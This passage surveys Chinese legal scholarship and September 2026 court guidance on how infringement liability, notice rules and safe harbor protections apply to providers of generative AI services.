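In *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制* (2024), Yang Xianbin of East China University of Political Science and Law also gives the provider both roles, but sets out the consequences in more detail. A provider that fails in its duty to review content would normally have only supplementary liability, and could recover what it paid from the person mainly at fault. If it knew or should have known of the infringement, it would be jointly liable and might owe punitive damages.

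The case for treating providers as intermediaries is most developed in copyright. In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, Xiong Qi (2025), a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, argues that Chinese policy documents never clearly separated providing content from providing a service, which leaves courts unsure which law to apply. When new kinds of online service appeared, courts usually applied the rules for companies that store users' files. Xiong admits that generative AI differs from storage and search in where its content comes from and how people use it, but thinks courts should still extend the rules by analogy and treat the platform as a network service provider.

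The platform would still be responsible for its model. If a particular prompt reliably reproduces an infringing work, Xiong thinks the platform may have to change the model's parameters. After receiving a valid notice, it would also have to label the parts of an output that draw on someone else's work.

Other scholars accept the intermediary approach but disagree about how the notice rule should apply to AI. In *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用* (2024), Xu Wei argues that the rule is a ground for liability, not an exemption, so courts can apply it to generative AI without an analogy. A complainant could identify the content with a screenshot or chat record. The provider would then have to prevent it from recurring, but only for a limited time and as far as the technology allows.

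In *生成式人工智能服务提供者避风港规则的类型化重构*, Wang Chongmin and Gu Jiayuan (2026) argue that the safe harbor rule should vary with the output. They consider content that barely changes the user's input especially likely to infringe, so they would add duties to warn users and promptly block such content. An article in Xihua University's journal, *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构*, proposes a "new type" of network service provider that would be liable for fault and have duties to respond to notices and prevent harm.

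The September 2026 opinions come closest to Xiong's method, though for harm to reputation and privacy rather than copyright. They let courts apply the notice rule by reference because, the drafters said, generative AI cases strongly resemble ordinary online infringement. In copyright cases, courts should weigh factors including the type of service, the source of the training data, each party's role in producing the output and what the provider earned. Under the opinions, a company that offers free open-source code and discloses the code's functions and security risks may escape all liability.

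The court's approach can coexist with Article 9. The Measures rank below the Civil Code and cannot change who owes damages under it, so a provider can be a producer in its dealings with the CAC and something close to an intermediary when a victim sues. But the opinions are guidance for courts, not a statute, and the Supreme People's Court explains in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) that it worked from existing law. A future AI law could still define the provider's role differently.
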